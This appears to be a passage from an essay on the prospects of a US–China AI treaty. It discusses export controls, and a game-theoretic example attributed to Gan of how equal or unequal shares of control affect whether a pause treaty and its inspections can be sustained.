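Export controls are harder to combine with a treaty. They might persuade China to negotiate by making a race look hopeless, but the United States can bargain with them only if it is willing to relax them in return. Amodei would keep them in place. If Washington tightens controls while it negotiates, Beijing may conclude that the talks are meant to hold it back. The controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which American inspectors would find harder to count than chips from TSMC.

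China might still welcome a treaty that enforced a tie. Suppose that in Gan's example a race would give the United States 60% of the control and China 40%. Compared with that race, a treaty that gave them equal shares would be worth 1.74 more to China and 1.26 more to the United States, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

The terms also affect how long such a treaty could last. If it preserved the 60–40 split, the two countries could sustain it only until about month 3 of the pause. By the same formulas, they could sustain it until about month 17 with equal shares. An American lead may therefore be most useful as a concession in exchange for Chinese compliance.

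A very large lead could make a treaty impossible. In Gan's example, if the United States expected to get more than two thirds of the control in a race, China would do better to wait than to restart after catching the United States cheating. China's threat to restart would then not be believable, so inspections could not deter an American violation. China would have little reason to trust the treaty, even if it was losing the race badly.
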